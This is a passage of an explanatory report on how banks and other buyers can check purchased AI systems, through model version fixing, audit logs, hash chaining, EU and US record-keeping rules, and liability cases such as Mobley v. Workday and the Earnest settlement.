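| Zero-knowledge proof | Several minutes per proof (2024) | 13 billion parameters | The mathematics, and that the auditor tested the weights the vendor committed to |

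Secure hardware seems the most practical choice for the dispute assistant, since customers are unlikely to wait several minutes for a proof of each reply. A proof for the credit score should be much faster because the calculation is much smaller. In either case, the vendor should also include its instructions, filters and other software in the check, since these can change while the weights stay the same. All three methods need the cooperation of whoever holds the weights.

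### Fixed versions, notice and retesting

A buyer can also ask for a contract that requires the model to stay the same. Model companies often offer both a general name, which they may point to newer versions, and a dated name for one version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes testing ChatGPT-5 under a general name twice, two months apart. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. The bank should ask the assistant's vendor to use a dated name.

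Even a dated model name fixes only part of the service. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration of a model with a dated name, but the promise doesn't cover its infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that a Claude model's behaviour had changed while its name stayed the same. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs. When the researchers later tried to restore the same conditions, it reasoned before answering in every run.

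Companies also retire fixed versions. Facchini compared the notice that companies promise for their standard models with what they gave.

| Company | Notice promised | Notice given for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None needed yet |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Unclear |

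OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons, but the company gave no reason. These promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of the contracts Facchini read guaranteed a stable model. The assistant's vendor can avoid such surprises by running a model with downloadable weights on its own machines.

The bank can spend the notice period testing the new version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update until it meets the buyer's standards. The bank could keep 400 past complaints with known outcomes, run both versions on them, and review the complaints where their results differ. If only 40 of the complaints came from customers who write imperfect English, the bank could miss a change of up to about 30 points in how the assistant treats those customers, so it should collect more of their complaints for the test.

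The bank may have little time to test the new version. If the model company gives three months' notice and the vendor spends two of them adapting its software, the bank has one month for testing. If the new version fails its tests and the old one is about to be withdrawn, the bank will need enough trained staff to handle disputes without the assistant.

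## Can anyone reconstruct a decision afterwards?

On 3 March the dispute assistant recommended rejecting a customer's claim for $240, and the bank refused the refund. She complained on 3 November because she suspected that the bank had held an earlier dispute against her, which she had filed after a thief copied her card. By then the vendor had rewritten the assistant's instructions twice and the model company had retired the model. The bank could no longer test the system that made the recommendation, so it needed an audit trail, meaning records from which someone can reconstruct a past decision and the version of the system that made it.

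### The records behind one refusal

The table lists what an investigator would want. The last two columns describe common practice, and a careful vendor may keep more.

| Record | What it would answer | Who holds it | Still there after eight months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What did she write? | Bank and assistant vendor | Usually |
| Retrieved documents | Which transaction record and refund policy did the assistant read? | Bank has the originals; the vendor may log what its software fetched | Often only today's versions |
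| Hidden instructions | Did they mention earlier disputes? | Assistant vendor | Perhaps, but seldom linked to her claim |
| Model version | Which model answered? | Assistant vendor and model company | The name requested, usually; the model that answered, less often |
| Settings | How random were the answers, and which filters were on? | Assistant vendor; the bank knows its own refund limits | Seldom |
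| Output | What did the assistant recommend, and how narrowly? | Bank and assistant vendor | The recommendation, yes; the probabilities, almost never |
| Tool actions | What did the assistant look up or change? | Assistant vendor; the bank's card system logs its own side | Partly |
| Human review | Did anyone check, and what did they see? | Bank | A name and a result, seldom what was on the screen |

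The bank has records of how a decision started and ended, but the vendor has most of the records of what happened in between. The model company is unlikely to help. OpenAI's standard policy in 2025, for example, was to delete business customers' requests within 30 days.

The vendor could fill most of the gaps by having its software write one log entry, like the one below, when the assistant makes its recommendation.

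| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | 48,211; 2026-03-03T14:07:52Z |
| Claim | D-7731 |
| Input | Customer's message, stored separately under the claim number |
| Retrieved | Transaction record as displayed; one earlier dispute; refund policy, version 12 |
| Instructions | Version 31 |
| Model requested and model that answered | The same dated name in both cases |
| Settings | Randomness 0.2; filter version 8 |
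| Tool actions | Transaction lookup, succeeded; no payment made |
| Output | Reject, 51%; refund, 49% |
| Hash of the previous entry | 64 characters, beginning 9f2c |

A separate entry would record that an employee approved the rejection 12 seconds later. With these two entries, an investigator could ask the vendor for version 31 of the instructions and check whether it told the assistant to be wary of people who had disputed a charge before. She could also see that the assistant was almost undecided and that the employee spent at most 12 seconds reviewing the rejection.

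Storing the records is easy, since 100,000 claims a year at 20 kilobytes each would take up only 2 gigabytes. A more common problem is that nobody has checked whether the records exist. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* states that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

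### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use.

The Act lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, such as credit scoring, engineers have to work out for themselves which events are "relevant". The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* offers one interpretation. It suggests logging each output with details of how the system produced it, and giving every dataset and training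 run an identifier, so that an investigator can trace a bad result back to the data behind it.

Providers and deployers must both keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer's in nearly identical terms. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. A firm outside finance that deleted its logs after six months might meet the minimum, though it would have to justify six months as appropriate. It would then have no logs to show a customer who complained after eight months.

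The duty also covers only logs under the firm's control. If the vendor computes the credit score on its own machines, it probably controls the log, and the bank may have little to keep. The Act's 2026 amendments help the vendor more than the bank here. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models or components must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. A score vendor could use this agreement to get logs from a supplier, but the bank is not a party to it.

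The amendments postponed the logging duties without changing them, because the supporting standards and national authorities were late. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, gives the new dates.

| System | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
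| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only once their design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if the design has not changed |

Credit scoring is an Annex III use, as Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, so the date its duties take effect moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The exemption for older systems could matter for much longer than the delay, because it depends on when the vendor first put that type and model of system on the EU market. If a score had been on sale since 2027 and its design hadn't changed, a bank could buy it in 2029 with no logging duties attached. Vendors will presumably argue about whether refitting a score to newer loans counts as a significant change.

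None of this would help the customer with the $240 charge, even in Europe, because resolving card disputes is probably not a high-risk use.

### US record-keeping rules

The United States has no general requirement to log what AI does in a bank. Instead, older rules apply depending on the kind of record, and they generally don't distinguish between records written by people and records produced by software.

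Regulation B requires a lender to keep each consumer credit application, and the recorded information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the applicant its decision. The period for most business credit is 12 months. A purchased credit score is part of the information the lender used, so the lender must keep the score. It does not have to keep the vendor's intermediate calculations, which it never had.

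For credit cards, Regulation Z requires a bank to investigate reasonably before it rejects a customer's claim of a billing error, and to keep evidence of its compliance for two years. If the customer's message in March counted as a valid notice of an error, the bank should still have evidence in November that it investigated. A copy of the refusal letter would prove only that it replied. The log of what the assistant looked up, and of the employee's 12-second review, would be much better evidence of whether the investigation was reasonable, though it might not favour the bank. The regulation's official interpretation requires only enough information to reconstruct the required records, and does not mention model versions or instructions.

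The rules for securities firms go further. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, a broker must keep business communications for at least three years, which would include a chatbot's messages to clients about their investments. The broker must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with a time-stamped trail of every change, from which it can recreate the original. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, has told firms that its existing rules apply to generative AI, and in December 2025 it suggested storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version a firm used and when. A bank's supervisor could copy this approach for the dispute assistant, but the OCC so far lists auditability only as something examiners may consider.

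### Logging standards

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that the EU AI Act leaves out. The main one is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems. A European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and ties it to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither was finished, with the international text in final draft and the European one out for national comment.

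iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, a catalogue page with part of the draft, lists a planned publication date of 30 May 2027. The European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 should follow two weeks later. If both arrive on time, vendors will have about six months before the credit scoring rules apply. Following a standard gives a vendor the legal benefit of the doubt, a "presumption of conformity", only after the Commission has reviewed the text and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

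To save time, the standards bodies can skip the formal vote on an AI standard if the national comments are favourable, and leave the comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional measure. Vendors may therefore have to build their logs to a first version with known faults. The approach can work quickly, though. A related standard on quality management was about to go out for comment in October 2025, and the bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

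The draft international standard *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, as posted by iTeh Standards, lists a broad range of things a log can contain, including inputs, outputs, decisions, error messages and snapshots of the system's state. An entry can have a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity rating. Three kinds of event can trigger an entry: ordinary operation, such as a user's request and its outcome; automated monitoring, such as a check that detects bias or drift; and human intervention.

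The firm requirements are narrower. Vendors must choose which events to log based on risk, and explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. They must make it possible to link related entries, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A vendor could therefore decide not to log the version of its hidden instructions and still conform, as long as it could defend the choice.

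VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes the information that logs must capture. Much of it concerns errors: codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery. The rest is context, such as times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Such a log would help an engineer investigate a crash, but nothing crashed when the assistant refused the $240 claim. The software did what its designers intended and may still have been wrong, so a log built around errors could show nothing unusual for 3 March.

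The European draft is more useful on two points. It counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a vendor could log that nobody reviewed a claim that should have been reviewed. It also links log retention to harm. If the harm from a hazardous situation is irreversible, the logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a refused mortgage, that could be far longer than six months.

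For the purposes of the Act, the drafters define traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough for "a competent authority or provider" to verify that the system was working as sold and within its intended purpose. This definition leaves out the bank and its customer. A log could meet it by showing that the assistant worked as sold, even when the customer's complaint is about how the assistant was designed to treat people like her.

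### Logging what agents do

The assistant's decisions are harder to reconstruct if the bank lets it take actions. Suppose it can pay refunds of up to $250, and it sends each claim to a second AI agent, from another vendor, for a fraud rating. If the assistant refuses a claim, a log of the conversation would contain the customer's messages and the refusal, but it might not contain the second agent's "high risk" rating or a list of the records that agent read.

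*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes recording "decision–action lineage", which follows a case from the source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation, decision and action to the effect and any feedback. Each stage has minimum fields, and each handoff between agents gets its own entry. The paper insists on separating a recommendation, a decision and its execution. Software often merges these, which leaves an investigator unable to tell whose mistake it was. In our example, "high risk" is an inference by one agent, "reject" is a recommendation by another, and the decision belongs to the employee or, if the bank has removed her, to a rule in the vendor's software.

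In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each agent an identifier that it presents to the systems it deals with, and keeping activity logs that are more detailed for agents that could do more harm. The bank's card system could then record which agent, from which company, asked for a transaction. This would give the bank its own record of events, in addition to the one from the assistant's vendor.

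Engineers have begun to agree on common fields for logs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has conventions for recording calls to language models and tools. They use separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that answered, which would reveal some substitutions that buyers now have to detect by experiment. By default, the conventions leave out the text of prompts and replies because it may be sensitive. A vendor that kept this default would have a record of when the assistant answered the customer and which model it used, but not of what it told her.

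Complete agent logs also get very long, as METR's investigators found at OpenAI. A bank would do better to search them by claim number, which works only if every agent in the chain records that number.

### Making later edits visible

A vendor that faces a lawsuit has a reason to tidy its log. Hash chaining makes later changes detectable. It relies on the fact that changing a file changes its hash. In a chained log, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

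*H*ᵢ = hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

In a toy version, each entry is a single number. Its hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the entry and dividing by 997. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Number logged | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer claims a refund | 240 dollars | 31 × 0 + 240 = 240 | 240 |
| 2. Assistant recommends rejection | 51% | 31 × 240 + 51 = 7,491 | 512 |
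| 3. Employee approves the rejection | 12 seconds | 31 × 512 + 12 = 15,884 | 929 |

In November, someone at the vendor changes 51% to 91% to make the recommendation look clear-cut. The second entry's hash should now be 552, but the log still has 512, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. If the forger replaces 512 with 552, the third hash should be 175, but the log has 929. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every hash from the altered entry to the end.

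A vendor that controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later hash in a moment, and the new chain will be consistent. The vendor must therefore send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the bank. If the bank received the hash 929 on the evening of 3 March, a log whose last hash that day is 175 cannot be the original. The bank can keep the hash without seeing the entries, so the vendor reveals nothing confidential. The vendor can still alter anything it wrote since the last hash it sent, which is a reason to send one every day or every hour.

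The toy formula is easy to cheat. If the forger also changes the review time from 12 seconds to 766, the last hash returns to 929 and the review looks more thorough. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a change.

The outsider can be the buyer, an auditor or a time-stamping service. Since 1995 the company Surety has printed a hash of its customers' records every week in the classified pages of the *New York Times*, and nobody could alter every copy. If the vendor arranges the hashes in a tree instead of a line, a client can check that its entry is in a log of a million entries from about 20 hashes, without reading other banks' entries.

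Chaining cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software wrote one for every event. The bank can catch some omissions by comparing counts. If it sent 310 claims on 3 March and the vendor's log contains 309, an entry is missing.

### What a log leaves open

Suppose the logs survive, and version 31 of the instructions did tell the assistant to be wary of customers with earlier disputes. The customer's suspicion would then look reasonable, but the log would not show that the instruction caused the refusal. The assistant's own written reasons would not show this either, because they may be wrong.

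The bank could ask the vendor to replay her claim 100 times with the instruction and 100 times without it. If the assistant rejected the claim 58 times with the instruction and 31 times without it, the difference would be 27 percentage points, plus or minus about 13, and the instruction would clearly have hurt customers in her position. The bank still couldn't be sure that the instruction caused her own rejection, because the assistant would have rejected her claim about a third of the time without it.

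A single replay is almost worthless because the answer may differ by chance. Setting the randomness to zero does not fully solve this. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to a language model 1,000 times at zero randomness and got 80 different answers. The server had been processing requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changed the rounding. After they rewrote the software so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical. Whoever runs the model can therefore make it repeatable, though somewhat slower, but the bank cannot. Once the model company has retired a model, a replay on its successor mainly shows how the successor behaves.

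A credit score is much easier to replay. If the vendor has kept the formula and the bank has kept the applicant's details, the same inputs should give the same score years later.

Keeping the evidence also conflicts with privacy. A customer may explain a disputed charge by mentioning an illness or a divorce, and someone could steal her message for as long as the bank keeps it. European data protection law requires firms to delete personal data they no longer need. In May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to users.

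Hash chains make deletion awkward, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The usual solution is to store the message elsewhere and put only a hash in the chain. The message is hashed together with a secret random number, so that nobody can work out the message by hashing guesses. The bank can later delete the message and the random number without breaking the chain, and can then still show that a message existed, but not what the customer wrote. For card disputes, the two-year retention period in Regulation Z seems a sensible minimum before deletion.

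Finally, the vendor decides which events to log, writes the software that logs them, and may be a defendant when someone asks to read the logs. Even METR, working inside OpenAI with the company's consent, had to ask for missing transcripts. VDE explains that under the international draft, outsiders can get access only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee to store the logs securely and delete them afterwards. A buyer should therefore settle its access in the contract, including what happens to old logs if it changes vendors.

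The bank can also keep its own copy of everything it sends to the assistant and receives back, without asking the vendor. It can ask the vendor to attach the instruction version and the name of the answering model to each reply, so the bank has both from the start. For the complaint in November, the bank would then have the customer's message, the recommendation, the review and the instruction version number, 31. It would still have to ask the vendor what instructions version 31 contained.

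## Do buyers check, and who is held liable when they do not?

A contractual right to see the vendor's logs does little for the bank if nobody there asks for them. All five positions assume that someone will check, or at least that the buyer will know when to refuse. Surveys record how many buyers say they check, and court cases show who is held liable when nobody does.

### What financial firms, insurers and hospitals report

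The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms on how well they understood the AI they used, whether they had built it or bought it. Among those that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% reported only "partial understanding" and 34% "complete understanding". The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party systems, in which an outside company does most of the development or deployment.

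The Bank of England and FCA published a new edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The table compares it with the earlier edition. The newer figures come from Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
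| Firms that responded | 118 | 196, of which 105 completed the full survey |
| Third parties' share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third parties' share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| Firms' understanding | 46% "partial", 34% "complete", for all their AI | 24% report deep knowledge of third-party systems, 77% of their own |

The last row shows that firms know far less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. It does not show a decline in understanding, because the two editions report understanding differently. Instead of deep knowledge, 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. The most common governance difficulty, which 54% named, was applying model risk management to vendors' models.

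Firms increasingly buy their most important systems from third parties. In 2024, third parties supplied about the same share of high-materiality systems as of all systems. In 2026, they supplied 53% of high-materiality systems and about 38% of the rest. High-materiality systems made up 7% of the 2026 total. The regulators cautioned against direct comparisons between years because different firms responded and the survey's scope changed. Ten firms reported 43% of all the systems, so the figures for systems are a poor guide to a typical small firm.

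About 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had company-wide AI policies or principles, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Wraight explains that regulated firms remain responsible for their own due diligence, even though the Treasury has now designated four cloud providers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) as critical third parties.

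American insurers report similar gaps. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, surveyed 93 health insurers in 16 states in late 2024 and early 2025. It found that 84% used AI or machine learning, and nearly a third did not regularly test their models for bias.

In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey of US hospitals. Of 2,425 hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their health-record software. Of the hospitals using models, 61% said they had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% said they had tested for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins, and those that built some of their own models, were more likely to test, so the hospitals most dependent on vendors were less likely to check the models they used.

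These surveys probably overstate how well buyers check. A hospital can truthfully report that it evaluated a model after comparing a few dozen predictions with patients' charts. It could also run a large test badly. The Epic sepsis model, for example, looked excellent to anyone who counted scores from after treatment had begun. British firms were answering their own regulators, so they had a reason to sound well informed. The surveys also do not show whether any buyer stopped using a model because of a bad result.

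A firm cannot report on models it does not know it has. In 2024, British firms listed embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow fastest.

### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, since July 2023. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) can impose civil penalties. The law is the closest thing to a trial of compulsory third-party audits, although researchers have no similar city without the law to compare it with.

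The audit is a simple comparison of how often the tool advances groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It uses the same ratio that lenders use for approval rates. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law also does not require any test for age or disability.

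For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer whose recruiters can overrule the software may conclude that it is exempt, and an outsider cannot tell that employer from one that ignored the law.

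For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. They found that auditors also faced great practical and cultural obstacles to getting data from employers and vendors. The vendor may hold the scores while the employer holds the applicants' race and sex, if the applicants disclosed them. Even an audit that needs only outputs can therefore fail because the auditor cannot get the data.

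The city's rules let several employers share an audit of one tool. An employer may rely on other employers' data if it contributed its own or has never used the tool before. Sharing makes audits cheaper, but a good combined ratio can hide one employer's poor ratio, as can happen when banks pool their loan records.

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller called the DCWP's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The DCWP had the most difficulty when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post audits, according to the comptroller's newsletter (copy posted by 100 Percent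 Bronx, 2025). The DCWP has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

The law fails before the depth of an audit matters, because the city relies on employers to disclose that they use these tools. Publishing a poor ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, and employers that publish nothing have so far run little risk. Florida's hurricane commission avoids this problem because insurers can't use a model to justify their rates until the commission accepts it. A city could require vendors to register their tools and customers, then ask each customer for its audit.

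### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software, and that nearly every employer rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. Workday replied that the discrimination laws cover employers and that it was not one.

US employment discrimination law extends the term "employer" to an employer's agents. In the case against Workday, the court rejected the argument that the company was an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be an agent, because its customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). On this theory, a company whose software recommends whom to reject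 may be an agent, while a company that sells a spreadsheet is not, even if an employer uses it to sort applicants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, had supported holding AI vendors directly liable, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In 2025 the agency stopped pursuing cases that rest only on a policy's unequal effects, so such claims now depend on private plaintiffs and the states.

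The surviving claims against Workday allege that its tools disproportionately excluded people by race, sex, age and disability, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company in June 2026.

On 16 May 2025, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. The standard at that stage is low. A court examines the evidence much more closely after the two sides have exchanged it, when the defendant usually asks the court to break up the collective (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

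On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined by then. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes, which would include applicants automatically. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" at issue. It says two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the hearing on breaking up the collective is set for 9 March 2027.

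Nobody has paid anything yet, and no court has decided whether the software discriminates. Mobley could not see the software, but one employer rejected him at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. The judge accepted this as a sign that software had made the decision, which was enough to begin the case. To stay in the collective, however, applicants must show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday argues that there is no evidence it did. Applicants have no way to know which features an employer had switched on. If the records do not survive, or are spread among hundreds of employers, that would probably help Workday.

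Employers can still be held liable even if the vendor may be liable too. In August 2025 another applicant, Arshon Harper, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM over hiring software it had bought from iCIMS, but did not sue iCIMS.

### The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its automated lending. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court ruled on them. Earnest built its own models rather than buying them from a vendor, but the case shows what evidence a regulator can use against a lender.

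According to the Massachusetts attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, one of Earnest's models scored applicants partly on the average default rate of former students at their college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants without at least a green card. The attorney general's investigators had the models' inputs, written policies, and internal chats in which staff discussed underwriters' biases and misapplied adjustments.

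Earnest had not tested its models for unequal effects, and the state treated that failure as part of the violation. Earnest's policy also required staff to certify in writing that each new lending criterion complied with the company's fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received a certificate.

The state's allegations about refusal letters come closest to a buyer's situation. Staff chose reasons from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the factors the models used, such as the college's default rate. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. Later, Earnest used a model to generate the reasons. When it failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the applicant had been refused without knowing how the lending model worked. This ignorance hurt Earnest's case. A loan officer at our bank is in much the same position when a credit score arrives with a reason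 code that makes no sense.

Earnest must now test its lending models for fairness every year, and again after events such as an update. For each application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used the prediction, and any later defaults. It must keep documentation of its automated decisions for four years, compared with the 25 months that Regulation B requires for consumer applications. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also announced that Earnest would stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule.

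The settlement requires Earnest to keep an inventory of every lending model it uses, including the training algorithm, the training data and the parameters. This would be difficult for any firm that buys its models. Our bank could not complete the inventory for its credit score without the vendor's cooperation. If other states copied this settlement for lenders that rely on vendors, those lenders would need outside-the-box access, and in part white-box access, to comply.

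### Who paid in other cases

The next table covers four other cases about software that firms bought. Two are from 2025, and two are earlier cases included for comparison. All four ended in settlements or agreed orders, so no court ruled on the merits.

| Case | What the buyers used | Who paid | Main evidence | Did opacity protect the defendant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid (2023) | Facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters | Nobody, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned the chain from using it for five years | False matches, and no proper accuracy tests | No. A vendor had refused to warrant accuracy, which made Rite Aid's failure to check look worse |
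| SafeRent (2024) | Scores for prospective tenants | The vendor, about $2.3 million | Rejections of tenants with housing vouchers | Not much. The tenants had not seen the formula, but a judge let them sue over its effects |
| RealPage (2025) | Software that recommended rents | Greystar and 25 other landlords, more than $141 million to tenants; the vendor paid nothing in its settlement with the US Justice Department | Statements by the companies about sharing private data | No. The landlords had supplied the data |
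| Workado (2025) | A detector of AI-written text | Nobody, but the FTC ordered the vendor to stop making unsupported claims | A test that found 53% accuracy, against 98% advertised | No. Testing the outputs was enough |

Both buyers and vendors have paid, so neither can assume that only the other will have to. Secrecy did little to protect firms when outsiders could measure the results or when the firm's own conduct was at fault. It helps a defendant more in a case like Mobley's, where each claimant must show that the software assessed them.

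Some plaintiffs now challenge the secrecy itself. In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold, another vendor of hiring software, arguing that its hidden scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If they are right, applicants would be entitled to see their reports and dispute errors.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has found failings in how more than 200 financial companies use AI, and lawyers expect it to respond with closer supervision and enforcement, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

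### Access or indemnity?

A buyer that fears a lawsuit can demand access to the model to find faults. It can also demand an indemnity, which takes less work and commits the vendor to covering the buyer's losses if someone sues.

Suppose our bank thinks there is a 2% chance each year of a discrimination claim over its credit score, and that a claim would cost $2.5 million, as Earnest's settlement did. Its expected loss is $50,000 a year. A thorough fairness test costs $40,000 and would halve the chance of a claim, which saves $25,000. A bank that cared only about liability would skip the test unless the chance of a claim were above 3.2%. A full indemnity from the vendor would save the whole $50,000, but one capped at the bank's annual fee of $80,000 would save only $1,600 a year on average (2% of $80,000).

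The figures are invented, but few buyers can avoid a cap on the vendor's liability. TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, reported in 2025 that 88% of AI vendors limited their own liability, while only 38% limited the customer's. In the British survey, 81% of firms relied on assurances and contracts, which suggests that most buyers have accepted these in place of access to the system. The survey does not show how many asked for access and were refused.

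Courts may refuse to enforce even an unlimited indemnity. In 2010 a US federal appeals court ruled that a property developer could not use one to pass its liability under disability and housing laws to its architect. The judges reasoned that a developer with such protection would have less reason to obey the law. A bank or employer that tried to pass all its liability for discrimination to a vendor could meet the same objection.

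Testing carries a legal risk of its own. If the bank finds that its score disadvantages one group and keeps using it, the test report could become the plaintiffs' best evidence. Some lawyers therefore advise clients to test under legal privilege, or to test less. Regulators can correct this by making it legally riskier not to test than to test. Massachusetts did so when it faulted Earnest for not testing. Under California employment rules that took effect in October 2025, a firm's efforts to test for bias, or the lack of them, are relevant to a discrimination claim.

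Other new laws leave the burden on the buyer. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice that they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Neither law gives employers a right to the vendor's data, so a small employer may become more liable without being better able to check the AI it buys.

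If Mobley wins, vendors will have a stronger reason to test their software, and they can fix the problems they find. They may also rewrite their contracts. Workday already emphasises that customers configure its software, and a vendor could require each customer to accept responsibility for the settings it chooses.

### How insurers treat AI losses

Many older policies do not mention AI, so coverage depends on the kind of loss. Employment practices insurance, for example, generally covers discrimination claims, which might include claims over a biased hiring tool. Insurers have begun to remove this uncertainty, mostly by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These could apply to injuries caused by a tool like the dispute assistant, but not to those caused by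 a conventional credit score. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI.

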